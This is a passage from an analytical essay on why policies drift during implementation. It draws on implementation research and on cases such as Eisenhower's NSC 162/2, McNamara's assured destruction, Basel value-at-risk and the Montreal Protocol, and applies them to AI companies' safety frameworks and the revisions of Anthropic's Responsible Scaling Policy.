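In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, promised the city of Oakland, California, more than $23 million in grants and loans, which it hoped would create about 3,000 jobs. The agency would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would then expand and hire minority workers. Several years later almost nothing had happened, even though, as *The EDA in Oakland* recounts, the money was available, local officials seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict.

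In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) found the reasons "prosaic and everyday". Most participants wanted the jobs the programme was meant to create. But they also had other projects, other deadlines and different legal duties, so agreements came late or fell apart and had to be renegotiated. Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 separate agreements that the programme needed.

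Suppose each approval has the same probability *p* of being granted, independently of the others. The second column shows the chance that all 70 are granted, which is *p* to the power of 70. The third column shows that chance if each refused approval can be sought once more.

| Agreement at each approval | Chance of passing all 70 | Chance with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
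| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 6% |

The second column shows the well-known result that even if every office says yes 99 times out of 100, the programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), Elinor Bowen replied that this leaves out most of what people do when they are refused. They ask again, and the third column shows how much that helps. They also combine several approvals into one, or get early approval from someone the others tend to follow. If the first office agrees 95 percent of the time, and each later office then follows 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of passing all 70 is about 89 percent. Hill and Hupe (2025), in *Implementing Public Policy*, add Bowen's point that the same offices usually deal with each other repeatedly, so their decisions, unlike a series of coin tosses, are influenced by reasons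 to cooperate.

Alexander (1989) criticised the original model more harshly in *Improbable Implementation*, finding no empirical basis for its probabilities and concluding that it fits only one special case of implementation. The arithmetic is best read as a warning about long chains, and I would not use it for forecasting.

The calculation about approvals also covers only whether and when a policy gets through, not whether it has changed by then. At 95 percent agreement, 70 approvals produce three or four refusals on average. If each refusal takes two months of persuasion to overcome, the policy is delayed by about seven months but arrives intact. If each objector instead agrees in return for an amendment, the policy may arrive on time but distorted by three or four changes that its authors did not want. Only distortion can be drift in the sense used here. Some of Bowen's tactics avoid delay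 by accepting distortion, since trimming a policy is a good way to get it approved. A policy that passes quickly may therefore have lost more of its original content than one that gets stuck.

Researchers can also mistake delay for failure by judging a policy too soon. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, argued that the usual study period of four to six years misses many critical features of policy-making. Some failures have nothing to do with the approvals. Pressman and Wildavsky also blamed the design of the Oakland programme, a problem that faithful implementation would not have fixed. The programme subsidised the employer's buildings first and relied on the hiring to follow, when the agency could have subsidised wages after the employer had hired people.

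### People with too much work, and people with other aims

Even after a policy is approved, the staff who apply it can change it. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how this happens among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Policies are typically written as if each case will get proper attention, but these workers have more cases than they have time for. So they sort people into types, ration their effort and lower their expectations of what the job can achieve. Their supervisors see few of their encounters with the public. Lipsky argued that once enough staff have settled into the same habits, those habits "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

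Hill and Hupe complain that readers often reduce Lipsky to the claim that front-line staff are hard to control. On their reading, Lipsky thought that most of these staff start out committed to service but take shortcuts because of their workload. Tighter control from above then makes things worse because it adds to the pressure on them. If heavy workloads are the cause, practice should vary between offices with the same rules but different caseloads, and it should move back towards the policy when staff get more time. An evaluator with four days left before a model's launch is under similar pressure, and has to decide what "thorough testing" can mean in that time, whatever the framework's drafters intended.

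Other staff have the time but want something different. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed this problem in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and a longer article two years later. An agency knows more about its own work than the legislators who direct it, and monitoring it closely is expensive. Even when legislators notice a departure, they may be unable to correct it. Suppose one chamber wants 20 factory inspections a year, the other wants 60, and they compromise on 40. An agency that dislikes inspections carries out only 20. The first chamber prefers this, so it blocks any bill to restore the 40. The agency could choose any number from 20 to 60 without being overruled, because any change would leave one chamber worse off.

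The three expected legislators to anticipate this and protect the bargain through procedure. Legislators can require an agency to announce its plans, take comments and give reasons, so that the groups who stand to lose can raise the alarm before the change is made. In a 1989 commentary, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that procedures that keep an agency responsive to current legislators also keep it responsive to later ones, who may not share the aims of those who made the deal. Similarly, obedient staff can't protect a policy from a successor with different ideas, as Kennan found when Nitze replaced him.

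A company's board or chief executive can usually reverse a subordinate's decision without anyone else's consent, provided they learn about it. For safety frameworks, the difficulty of finding out about such decisions therefore matters more than the difficulty of reversing them.

### Allies who want something in return

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region, needed local support. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) traces what the TVA gave up to get it. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their network of advisers, who had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers were prominent. This won over potential opponents but also gave them influence inside the TVA, whose positions moved towards theirs. The programme did little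 for tenant farmers and largely passed over the Black colleges. The TVA also came into conflict with other federal agencies that the Farm Bureau disliked, and it retreated from a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

Selznick called this co-optation. An organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to remove a threat, and they then change what it does. The TVA gave way on farming and land, where its allies had interests to protect, and held firm on public electricity, where they had fewer. One could defend this as a good bargain, since the electricity programme had powerful enemies and might not have survived without local support. But that defence works only if electricity mattered more than helping poor farmers.

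Historians have questioned this account. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* re-examines the same organisation and gives more weight to conflicts over the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and domination. If the decisive fights were among leaders, it is too simple to say that local interests captured the programme, because some leaders had wanted the alliance for their own reasons. The same doubt arises whenever a regulator that depends on companies for access and expertise ends up agreeing with them. It may have given way, or it may have chosen officials who already agreed with the companies.

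### When the stand-in replaces the goal

Staff cannot refer back to a policy's purpose for every decision, so organisations give them rules, measures and procedures to follow instead. Staff can then end up pursuing any of these in place of the purpose.

*Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) describes how officials come to value rules for their own sake. A large organisation needs reliable conduct, so it trains its officials to respect the rules, and it instils somewhat more respect than the work needs as a margin of safety. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension also reward caution. Officials then apply a rule even in cases its drafters did not foresee, where doing so defeats the rule's purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. He thought officials' vested interests were only part of the explanation, because people also take pride in the way they have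 learned to do their work.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required, although he had spent the time on an American ship and at an American base. The case is weaker than Merton makes it, because the naturalisation bureau gave a reason for its decision rather than applying the rule by reflex. It explained that treating the base as American soil would mean deciding an international question outside its authority. The $13 billion ceiling that American officers were still planning around in 1950 fits Merton's theory better.

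The substitution can happen faster with measures. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. British economists had found a steady relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy, but it depended on how banks and borrowers behaved, and their behaviour changed when the rules did. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

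Choosing a model by its score on a safety test can make the score misleading, even if nobody games the test. Suppose that the score is the model's true safety plus luck, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If a developer trains many versions and keeps one that scores ten points above the average, five of those points are, on average, luck. Gaming adds to this, because people find ways to raise the score that do nothing for safety. In either case, the score should look better than independent evidence of the model's safety. If results improve just as much on fresh tests that nobody has trained or selected against, the score is still a sound measure.

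Compliance procedures can also replace the goal, and this substitution may spread from one organisation into the law. Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), which draws on decades of her research, describes how this happened in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave little detail about what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, and told employers in their professional journals that these would protect them in court. The procedures spread until they looked like what any responsible employer would have. Judges then began to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked, so the regulated organisations had helped to define what the law meant.

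Employers' compliance staff thus made parts of the act easier to satisfy, even as the commission in Mahoney and Thelen's example was growing stronger. But such procedures can sometimes have a real effect. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) compared 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, while making specific people responsible for the result did noticeably more. A compliance office set up for show may therefore still do some good if someone in it is responsible for the outcome.

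### What the people at the top can't see

In Edelman's cases, people at least use the procedure. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a wider gap between policy and practice in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, and funding or legitimacy depends on it. Following those policies closely might disrupt the actual work or conflict with another policy adopted for the same reason. Managers can avoid these problems by keeping the policy separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They avoid inspecting closely and trust the staff to do a decent job. Schools are the standard example, since they check teachers' credentials and pupils' grades carefully but seldom look at the teaching.

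Meyer and Rowan describe words and practice as loosely related. Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), which draws on studies of Swedish local government among other cases, argues that they can contradict each other. An organisation faces groups whose demands conflict, so it may satisfy some of them with talk and decisions and others with action. A strong public statement can then make the opposite action easier, because the people who would have objected feel that they have won. Brunsson also saw some value in hypocrisy. It can keep an aim alive in an organisation that cannot yet act on it, and an organisation whose stated aims never went beyond its actions would have low standards.

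The sign of decoupling is a new policy that changes nobody's budget, staffing or deadlines. A policy adopted in good faith looks much the same in its first months, so an observer has to wait, or ask whether anyone has ever delayed or cancelled something because of it.

Decoupling suits managers who would rather not look closely, but Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes people who missed a danger despite many layers of review. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber rings used to seal these joints had shown damage as early as 1981. Each time, engineers examined the damage, found a reason to think the safety margin was still acceptable and recorded this through the normal channels. Each acceptance became the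 baseline for the next, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

Several levels of managers reviewed every flight, and each level received a shorter summary than the one below. A doubt that filled pages at the lowest level could be listed as resolved by the time it reached the highest, or be missing altogether. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them after a private discussion, and the senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour and the flow of paperwork conceal information even when nobody intends to hide it.

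The presidential commission that investigated the accident had been less forgiving. It thought that managers at the responsible space centre tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally when they should have reported them to their superiors. The two accounts differ on the managers' intent, which documents rarely settle. Their practical implications differ less, because in both accounts a senior official who reads only the summaries will approve things that the engineers doubt. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found a similar pattern with insulating foam. This finding supports Vaughan's account, but it is not fully independent because she contributed to the board's work.

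### Should a policy come through unchanged?

The explanations so far treat the original policy as the thing to preserve, an assumption Wildavsky came to doubt. After Pressman's death, he wrote a new chapter for their book with Giandomenico Majone. In this chapter, *Implementation as Evolution*, Majone and Wildavsky (1979) argued that a policy is unfinished when its authors sign it, because people discover many of its constraints only by trying to carry it out. Implementing the policy therefore means working out what it can be, which changes it. Hill and Hupe summarise this revised view of implementation as learning, adaptation and exploration.

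Majone and Wildavsky's view that policies evolve during implementation is clearly partly right for the early safety frameworks. Karnofsky called them prototypes, and a team that applied a prototype exactly as written would be missing the point. But organisations tend to keep the version of a policy that suits them, and if implementation defines the policy, nobody can say that an implementation has departed from it. Majone and Wildavsky are persuasive about means. One can accept that staff must discover the right tests and safeguards as they go, and still ask them to justify each change by the purpose that the drafters stated.

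Richard Matland tried to say when each view applies. Reviewing the field in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), Matland sorted policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause:

- With clear goals and little conflict, implementation is administrative, and success depends mostly on resources. Matland's example is the eradication of smallpox.
- With clear goals and a lot of conflict, it is political. The stronger side gets its way, as in the American fights over busing children to desegregated schools.
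- With vague goals and little conflict, it is experimental. Local conditions shape the result, and different places can learn from each other, as in the preschool programme Head Start.
- With vague goals and a lot of conflict, it is symbolic. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, a study of Greek universities, restate Matland's conclusion that the strength of local coalitions decides the outcome in such cases.

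Ambiguity therefore helps in the experimental case, where people broadly want the same thing but do not yet know what works. They are better off with room to try things than with a precise but wrong rule. Ambiguity can also help a policy get adopted, because supporters can sign a vague text without first settling every disagreement. It does harm once the parties want different things, because whoever is strongest locally can then read the text as they like. *And the rest is implementation* (Hupe and Hill, 2016) makes a related complaint about research that treats implementation as whatever is left over after goal-setting. Such research gives little attention to ambiguity and conflict, so it only partly explains disappointing results.

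A policy can also move from one type to another even if its wording stays the same. A framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards may work well as an experiment while it costs the company little. When a delay would mean losing customers to a competitor, conflict rises over what "appropriate" means.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are more useful for understanding a case afterwards than for predicting one. Najam cites Laurence O'Toole's survey of more than 300 implementation studies, which found that researchers did not agree on which variables were crucial. There are many possible causes and few comparable cases, and several causes can operate at once. For example, a company's evaluators might cut corners because they are overworked, while the managers above them see only a summary and the test has become a target.

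Still, the explanations do not all predict the same thing, and a case that fits one of them can count against another.

| Mechanism | What one should find if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many approvals | Long delays, or a series of small amendments that match particular objectors | The policy changes while it needs few approvals, or passes them all quickly and intact |
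| Overworked front-line staff | Practice varies with workload under identical rules | Extra time and staff make no difference |
| Agents with their own aims | Results move towards what the agents are known to prefer, within limits that their superiors cannot or do not correct | Results move against the agents' preferences, or superiors ordered the change |
| Co-optation | Concessions cluster where an absorbed ally has interests, and follow the alliance in time | The concessions came before the alliance, or do not benefit the ally |
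| Goal displacement | Staff cite a rule but not its reason, and apply it where it defeats its purpose | Staff make exceptions when the purpose calls for them, or give a good reason for refusing |
| A measure replacing the goal | The score improves and independent evidence does not | Fresh tests that nobody has targeted improve equally |
| Compliance staff shaping the law | Courts or regulators accept companies' own procedures as proof of compliance | Courts or regulators check results and reject procedures that do not work |
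| Decoupling | A public policy has no effect on budgets, staffing or deadlines, even after several years | The policy has stopped or delayed something that the organisation wanted to do |
| Structural secrecy | Doubts appear in detailed records and fade in the summaries for senior people | Senior people knew of the doubts and went ahead, or someone deliberately hid them |

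## Did other doctrines change in the same way?

Containment is only one case, and historians have studied it closely partly because Kennan complained about it for so long. The four policies below, two from American nuclear strategy, one from banking regulation and one from environmental law, had different outcomes. The environmental policy became stricter, much as its authors had planned.

### Project Solarium and NSC 162/2

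Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 after promising both to resist communism and to balance the budget. That May, in the White House solarium, he and his advisers agreed to have three teams each argue for a different strategy. Hudson (2023) recounts in *Solarium at 70* that the teams worked for six weeks in the basement of the National War College. Kennan, by then retired from the foreign service, led the team that argued for containment. A second team proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if the Soviets crossed it. The third wanted to break up the bloc through political and covert pressure.

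James Lay summarised the results in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953). Kennan's team still wanted to concentrate on the few countries in Asia and the Middle East that could become strong, and to negotiate over Germany. But it estimated that its programme would cost not much less than $40 billion a year in the long run, the figure Nitze had privately estimated for NSC-68. It also suggested that the United States consider announcing that it would feel free to use atomic weapons against local aggression. By 1953, Kennan's containment was closer to the militarised kind than his memoirs suggest.

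The council combined the three reports. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *JCS and National Policy*, the council kept the aims of Kennan's team at the centre and added a list of places where an attack would mean war, as well as some of the third team's aggressive measures. Unlike the drafters of NSC-68, the drafters worked with a budget in mind. The administration hoped to hold military spending to $40 billion in the 1955 fiscal year. Treasury and budget officials wanted the paper to treat unsound finances as nearly as dangerous as the Soviet Union, but the majority ranked the Soviet threat first.

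Eisenhower approved the result, NSC 162/2, on 30 October. The paper called for three kinds of military strength: a strong posture "with emphasis on" the ability to inflict massive retaliatory damage, forces that could move quickly against local aggression, and a base for mobilising in a general war (National Security Council, 1953). It also noted a weakness in the first: the threat of general war would become less useful against local aggression as such a war became more devastating for both sides.

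The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, had objected to the words "with emphasis on". They wanted a posture that would "include" emphasis on retaliation, as one element among several. At the council's meeting on 29 October, Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the navy, warned that the stronger wording would give the retaliatory force first priority and unbalance the other forces (National Security Council, 1953). George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, replied that without that wording there would be no new policy. Eisenhower sided with Humphrey because he wanted a clear priority, and he refused to have the Chiefs' dissent recorded in the minutes. But he promised to reconsider if they later found that the paragraph was harming national security, and the council attached this promise to the policy.

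Work on smaller forces had begun before the paper was final. On 16 October, two weeks before Eisenhower approved it, Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, asked the Chiefs to plan for between 2.5 and 3 million people in uniform, down from about 3.5 million. In December they agreed on 2.815 million. The army would lose almost a third of its soldiers by 1957, while the air force would grow. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, later called this a "directed verdict" because he believed the Chiefs had started from fixed ceilings. Joining the strategy to a budget avoided Acheson's omission in 1950, but made it harder to tell whether the strategy had determined the cost or the other way round. According to the official history, there were sound military reasons for bringing troops home and relying on new weapons, even if doing so also saved money.

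### From "with emphasis on" to "massive retaliation"

On 12 January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, publicly explained the new strategy in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (Dulles, 1954). He said the basic decision was "to depend primarily upon a great capacity to retaliate, instantly". "Depend primarily" was stronger than "with emphasis on", and "instantly" was new. Dulles also said that local defence would always be important, but few people remembered this. Even the phrase "massive retaliation" was shortened from his statement that "massive retaliatory power" would reinforce local defences.

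NSC 162/2 was secret, so the public could not check the speech against it. Ten weeks after the speech, Time's *The New Focus* (1954) described a confused national discussion about what Dulles had meant. Dulles restated his qualifications to the doctrine, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, denied that the country was relying on a single weapon. In *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), the political scientist Hans Morgenthau objected that officials were explaining the doctrine away while still eliminating three army divisions and cutting the navy by 100,000 people. With fewer conventional forces, he argued, the country would more often have to choose between doing nothing and dropping an atomic bomb.

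Morgenthau's argument suggests that the budget did more than the slogan to displace the qualified policy, because it changed what the armed forces could do rather than what people thought the policy was. The official history similarly concludes that the Chiefs' plan could support several interpretations, and that the budgets for fiscal 1955 and 1956 resolved the ambiguity in favour of massive retaliation. The American stockpile grew from about a thousand atomic weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961, according to the National Park Service.

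Only part of this was drift. Eisenhower had chosen the emphasis on retaliation himself, after hearing the objections, and the slogan conveyed that choice fairly well. But the slogan left out the drafters' warning that the threat would lose its power to deter local attacks, and the cuts fell mainly on the forces meant to meet such attacks. The administration kept reviewing its policy, and by December 1954 the council's planners had drafted a revision. But it never repeated the Solarium exercise or made it a standard procedure. Hudson finds that the exercise became highly regarded only decades later, helped by the release of its papers in the 1980s.

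### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, had to decide how many nuclear weapons were enough. At first he justified the force by its ability to hit Soviet weapons. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* gives the force's first task as striking back at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Arms Control Wonk (2011) explains that this standard has no natural limit, because the Soviet Union could respond to each new American missile by building more targets.

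McNamara found a limit in "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack on American forces. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, he suggested that killing about 55 million people and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough, though he admitted that nobody could calculate the required level precisely. Once the United States had this capability, the armed services would have to justify any further offensive weapons by how much they limited damage to the United States. McNamara argued that this benefit shrank with each addition, and that the Soviets could cancel it out for less than the United States would spend to create it. This gave him an argument against requests such as a new bomber,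 since 200 of them would have cost $8.9 billion to $11.5 billion over five years.

The officers who chose the targets worked from different priorities. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review of June 1964 that put Soviet nuclear forces first and treated cities and industry as a "secondary concern". Only one of the five attack options included cities. For the most important nuclear targets, planners wanted a 95 percent chance of severe damage, which could mean assigning several weapons to one target. In 1969 the smallest option still aimed about 1,750 weapons at Soviet nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* concludes that assured destruction never took effect in the war plans, because McNamara had not changed them.

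That goes slightly too far. The reviewers also discussed what it would take to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies, in language that the archive traces to McNamara. The difference would have mattered little to Soviet civilians. The Defense Department estimated in the early 1960s that an attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 55 million of them, as many as McNamara thought sufficient for assured destruction.

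In public, however, McNamara called assured destruction the essence of deterrence in his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, and listeners could easily have thought he was describing the war plan. The doctrine was decoupled from the war plan, but it did affect what the government bought. The number of American land-based missiles levelled off at 1,054 in 1967, well below what the air force had once wanted. The doctrine wasn't the only reason, since the Vietnam War was competing for the same money and McNamara may have settled on the total first and justified it afterwards. It also limited missiles more effectively than warheads. From 1970 the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads rose even though the number of launchers did not.

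McNamara's defenders can reasonably say that buying weapons and planning a war are different problems. The mistake was using one phrase for both, because a minimum level of retaliation is a sensible basis for buying weapons, but a president in a crisis would want other choices.

### Value-at-risk in the Basel rules

Value-at-risk began as a way for a bank's managers to see how much its traders might lose. It is the loss a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. J.P. Morgan popularised the measure in the early 1990s, after its chairman asked for a daily one-page report on the whole firm's risks.

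In 1996 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. National supervisors had to approve each model. The committee required 99 percent confidence over ten days and set the capital requirement at three or more times the result. The usual way to approximate a ten-day figure is to multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, so the $10 million becomes about $32 million and the minimum capital requirement about $95 million.

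To check the models, the rules required banks to compare their actual results with the forecasts over 250 trading days. A bank whose losses exceeded the forecast on five or more of those days could face a multiplier of up to four. But value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the rare losses might be. Suppose a bank guarantees $1 billion of bonds that have a 0.5 percent chance of becoming worthless during the period and otherwise lose nothing. Its value-at-risk at 99 percent is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1 percent.

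This mattered less while value-at-risk was one of several numbers that managers could discuss and discount. Once it determined how much capital banks had to hold, they had a reason to prefer positions and models that kept it low, because capital is expensive. In 2001, *An Academic Response to Basel II*, by Jon Danielsson, Charles Goodhart and others, warned that such models treat market risk as if banks' own behaviour did not affect it. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices can prompt all of them to sell at once and make the fall worse.

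By 2007 many banks held large amounts of highly rated mortgage securities in their trading books. Recent prices had been calm, so the models showed little risk. When the market collapsed, some banks' losses exceeded their daily forecasts far more often than two or three times a year. The Basel Committee later acknowledged that trading losses had been well above the minimum capital its rules required. The checks on the models worked as designed, but they raised capital requirements only after the losses had occurred. Bad mortgage lending, high debt and reliance on short-term borrowing contributed more to the crisis than value-at-risk did, but value-at-risk allowed banks to hold some of the worst assets with very little capital.

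In 2009 the committee added a second value-at-risk calculation based on a period of severe stress, and a charge for the risk that borrowers would default or be downgraded. In 2016 it decided to set capital using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, instead of value-at-risk. The guaranteed bonds have a 0.5 percent chance of losing $1 billion, which is a fifth of those cases, so their expected shortfall is $200 million, while their value-at-risk is zero. The committee kept value-at-risk for checking the models, because counting how often losses exceed a single number is simple. Several large jurisdictions have postponed the new rules.

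Value-at-risk had nearly the same definition in J.P. Morgan's report and the Basel rules, but the rules used it for a different purpose. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion. The 1996 decision to use it was defensible, because the alternative formula was crude and the new rules rewarded banks for measuring their risks more carefully. The later changes were adaptation, but they came after the damage had been done.

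### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. When governments signed the treaty, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet settled what caused it. The treaty at first required industrial countries only to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

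The drafters expected to revise these numbers. They required the parties to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, with advice from panels of experts. To adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, the parties needed consensus or, if that failed, a two-thirds vote that also represented at least half of the parties' combined consumption. An adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it, without national ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

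By 1988 there was strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone, and DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They also used amendments to add other chemicals and create a fund that helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Production of the chemicals in the treaty has since fallen by about 99 percent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

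This was almost entirely adaptation. The purpose stayed the same, the numbers changed because the evidence had changed, and the authors had specified in advance who could change them and how. Outsiders could also check the results. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No government had reported this production, so a system based only on countries' declarations would have missed it.

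The treaty also had unusual advantages. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes, so stricter limits threatened them less. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many CFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too. This extended the treaty beyond its original purpose, but governments did it openly, through an amendment that each country had to ratify.

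### What separated the four

| Policy | Stated purpose | Attached money | Who could revise it | Feedback from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC 162/2 | Resist the Soviet Union without seriously weakening the American economy | Spending and manpower targets, chosen alongside the strategy | The president, with the council's advice | Regular reviews, but no clear test of whether the threat deterred local attacks |
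| Assured destruction | Deter nuclear attack, and show when there are enough weapons | Purchases of missiles and bombers | McNamara for purchases, though military planners wrote the target lists | Intelligence about Soviet forces, but no experience of nuclear war |
| Value-at-risk | Inform managers, and later determine bank capital | The capital each bank had to hold | Banks for their models, with supervisors' approval, and the Basel Committee for the rules | Daily comparison with real losses, but few observations of crises |
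| Montreal Protocol | Protect the ozone layer | Industry's costs, and from 1990 a fund for poorer countries | The parties together | Expert reviews and direct measurement of the atmosphere |

Money was at stake in all four policies, so that alone explains little. Who gained from which reading seems to matter more, and a policy is safer if the people who apply it don't profit from weakening it. The Treasury gained from the reading of NSC 162/2 that stressed retaliation, and banks gained from a low value-at-risk. McNamara, by contrast, could save money by applying his yardstick strictly, and some chemical companies stood to gain from a faster phase-out.

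The feedback also differed in quality. Scientists could measure ozone and chlorine directly. Banks had plenty of data, but very little of it came from the turbulent days that mattered most, so it could mislead them.

### How far the cases apply to AI companies

Value-at-risk is the closest parallel to a safety framework. Both have a company measure its own risk with its own methods, and the result determines how much it must spend on protection. But a bank could not approve its own model or set the multiplier. An AI company under a voluntary framework writes the threshold, chooses the test, judges the result and can change all three. Banks also learned every trading day whether their forecasts had held. An AI company has no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a year without one is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

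Competition is another difference. Eisenhower's armed services competed for shares of one budget, but the president could impose a decision on all of them. The Montreal parties restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out less attractive. A company that keeps a strict voluntary framework has no such protection against a rival with a looser one. It also cannot easily sell a substitute for a more capable model, as chemical companies could for CFCs. Companies do publish their frameworks, however, whereas the public could not read NSC 162/2 in 1954. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a framework, even if they seldom see the test results or internal arguments behind a decision.

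A company can correct a bad threshold in weeks, while the Basel Committee took until 2016 to choose a replacement for value-at-risk. But a company can also remove a good threshold just as quickly, whereas the Montreal drafters' slower procedure gave opponents time to object.

Four cases cannot show how often policies drift. They are included because they left good records and ended differently, and a policy that officials applied as written for 30 years would probably have attracted less attention. The cases also differ in several ways at once. The Montreal Protocol had a planned review, good measurements, few producers and available substitutes, and a single success can't show which of these it needed. The review schedule might be the least important of them, so an AI company that copied only the schedule might not get the same result.

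## What happened to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

The governments behind the Montreal Protocol agreed in advance who could change its limits and how. Anthropic also planned from the start to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it left the decision to its own board. It published the first version on 19 September 2023, and the ninth took effect on 8 July 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped a promise to stop training and releasing models if Anthropic could not make them safe enough. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, led the rewrite. He thinks the new version fixed a badly designed policy, though critics say Anthropic broke its promise.

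### What the policy was for in 2023

The first version matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would be like. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

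When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that in 2023 it had hoped the policy would make its own teams treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. It had also hoped that each time a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. It had expected some later safeguards, such as protection against state-backed attackers, to be too hard for one company, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

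Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the effect on rivals a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies usually become much more interested in those practices.

Anthropic wrote its list of hopes when it had a change to defend, but writing from 2023 supports much of it. In an essay that year, Karnofsky hoped that such policies would build a broad consensus for pausing under certain conditions, which would make good regulation easier to pass. A pause was therefore part of the idea from the beginning, though he mainly expected it to come through regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy more bluntly, as "a public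 commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

Some people doubted from early on that the policy could bind anyone. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that critics thought a voluntary pause was unrealistic. One commenter on that post remembers repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers, and that the company would rewrite the ASL-4 requirement before it had to meet it. The commenter says almost all of them dismissed this. This is one person's recollection, but the prediction about the rewrite was correct.

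### The escape clause

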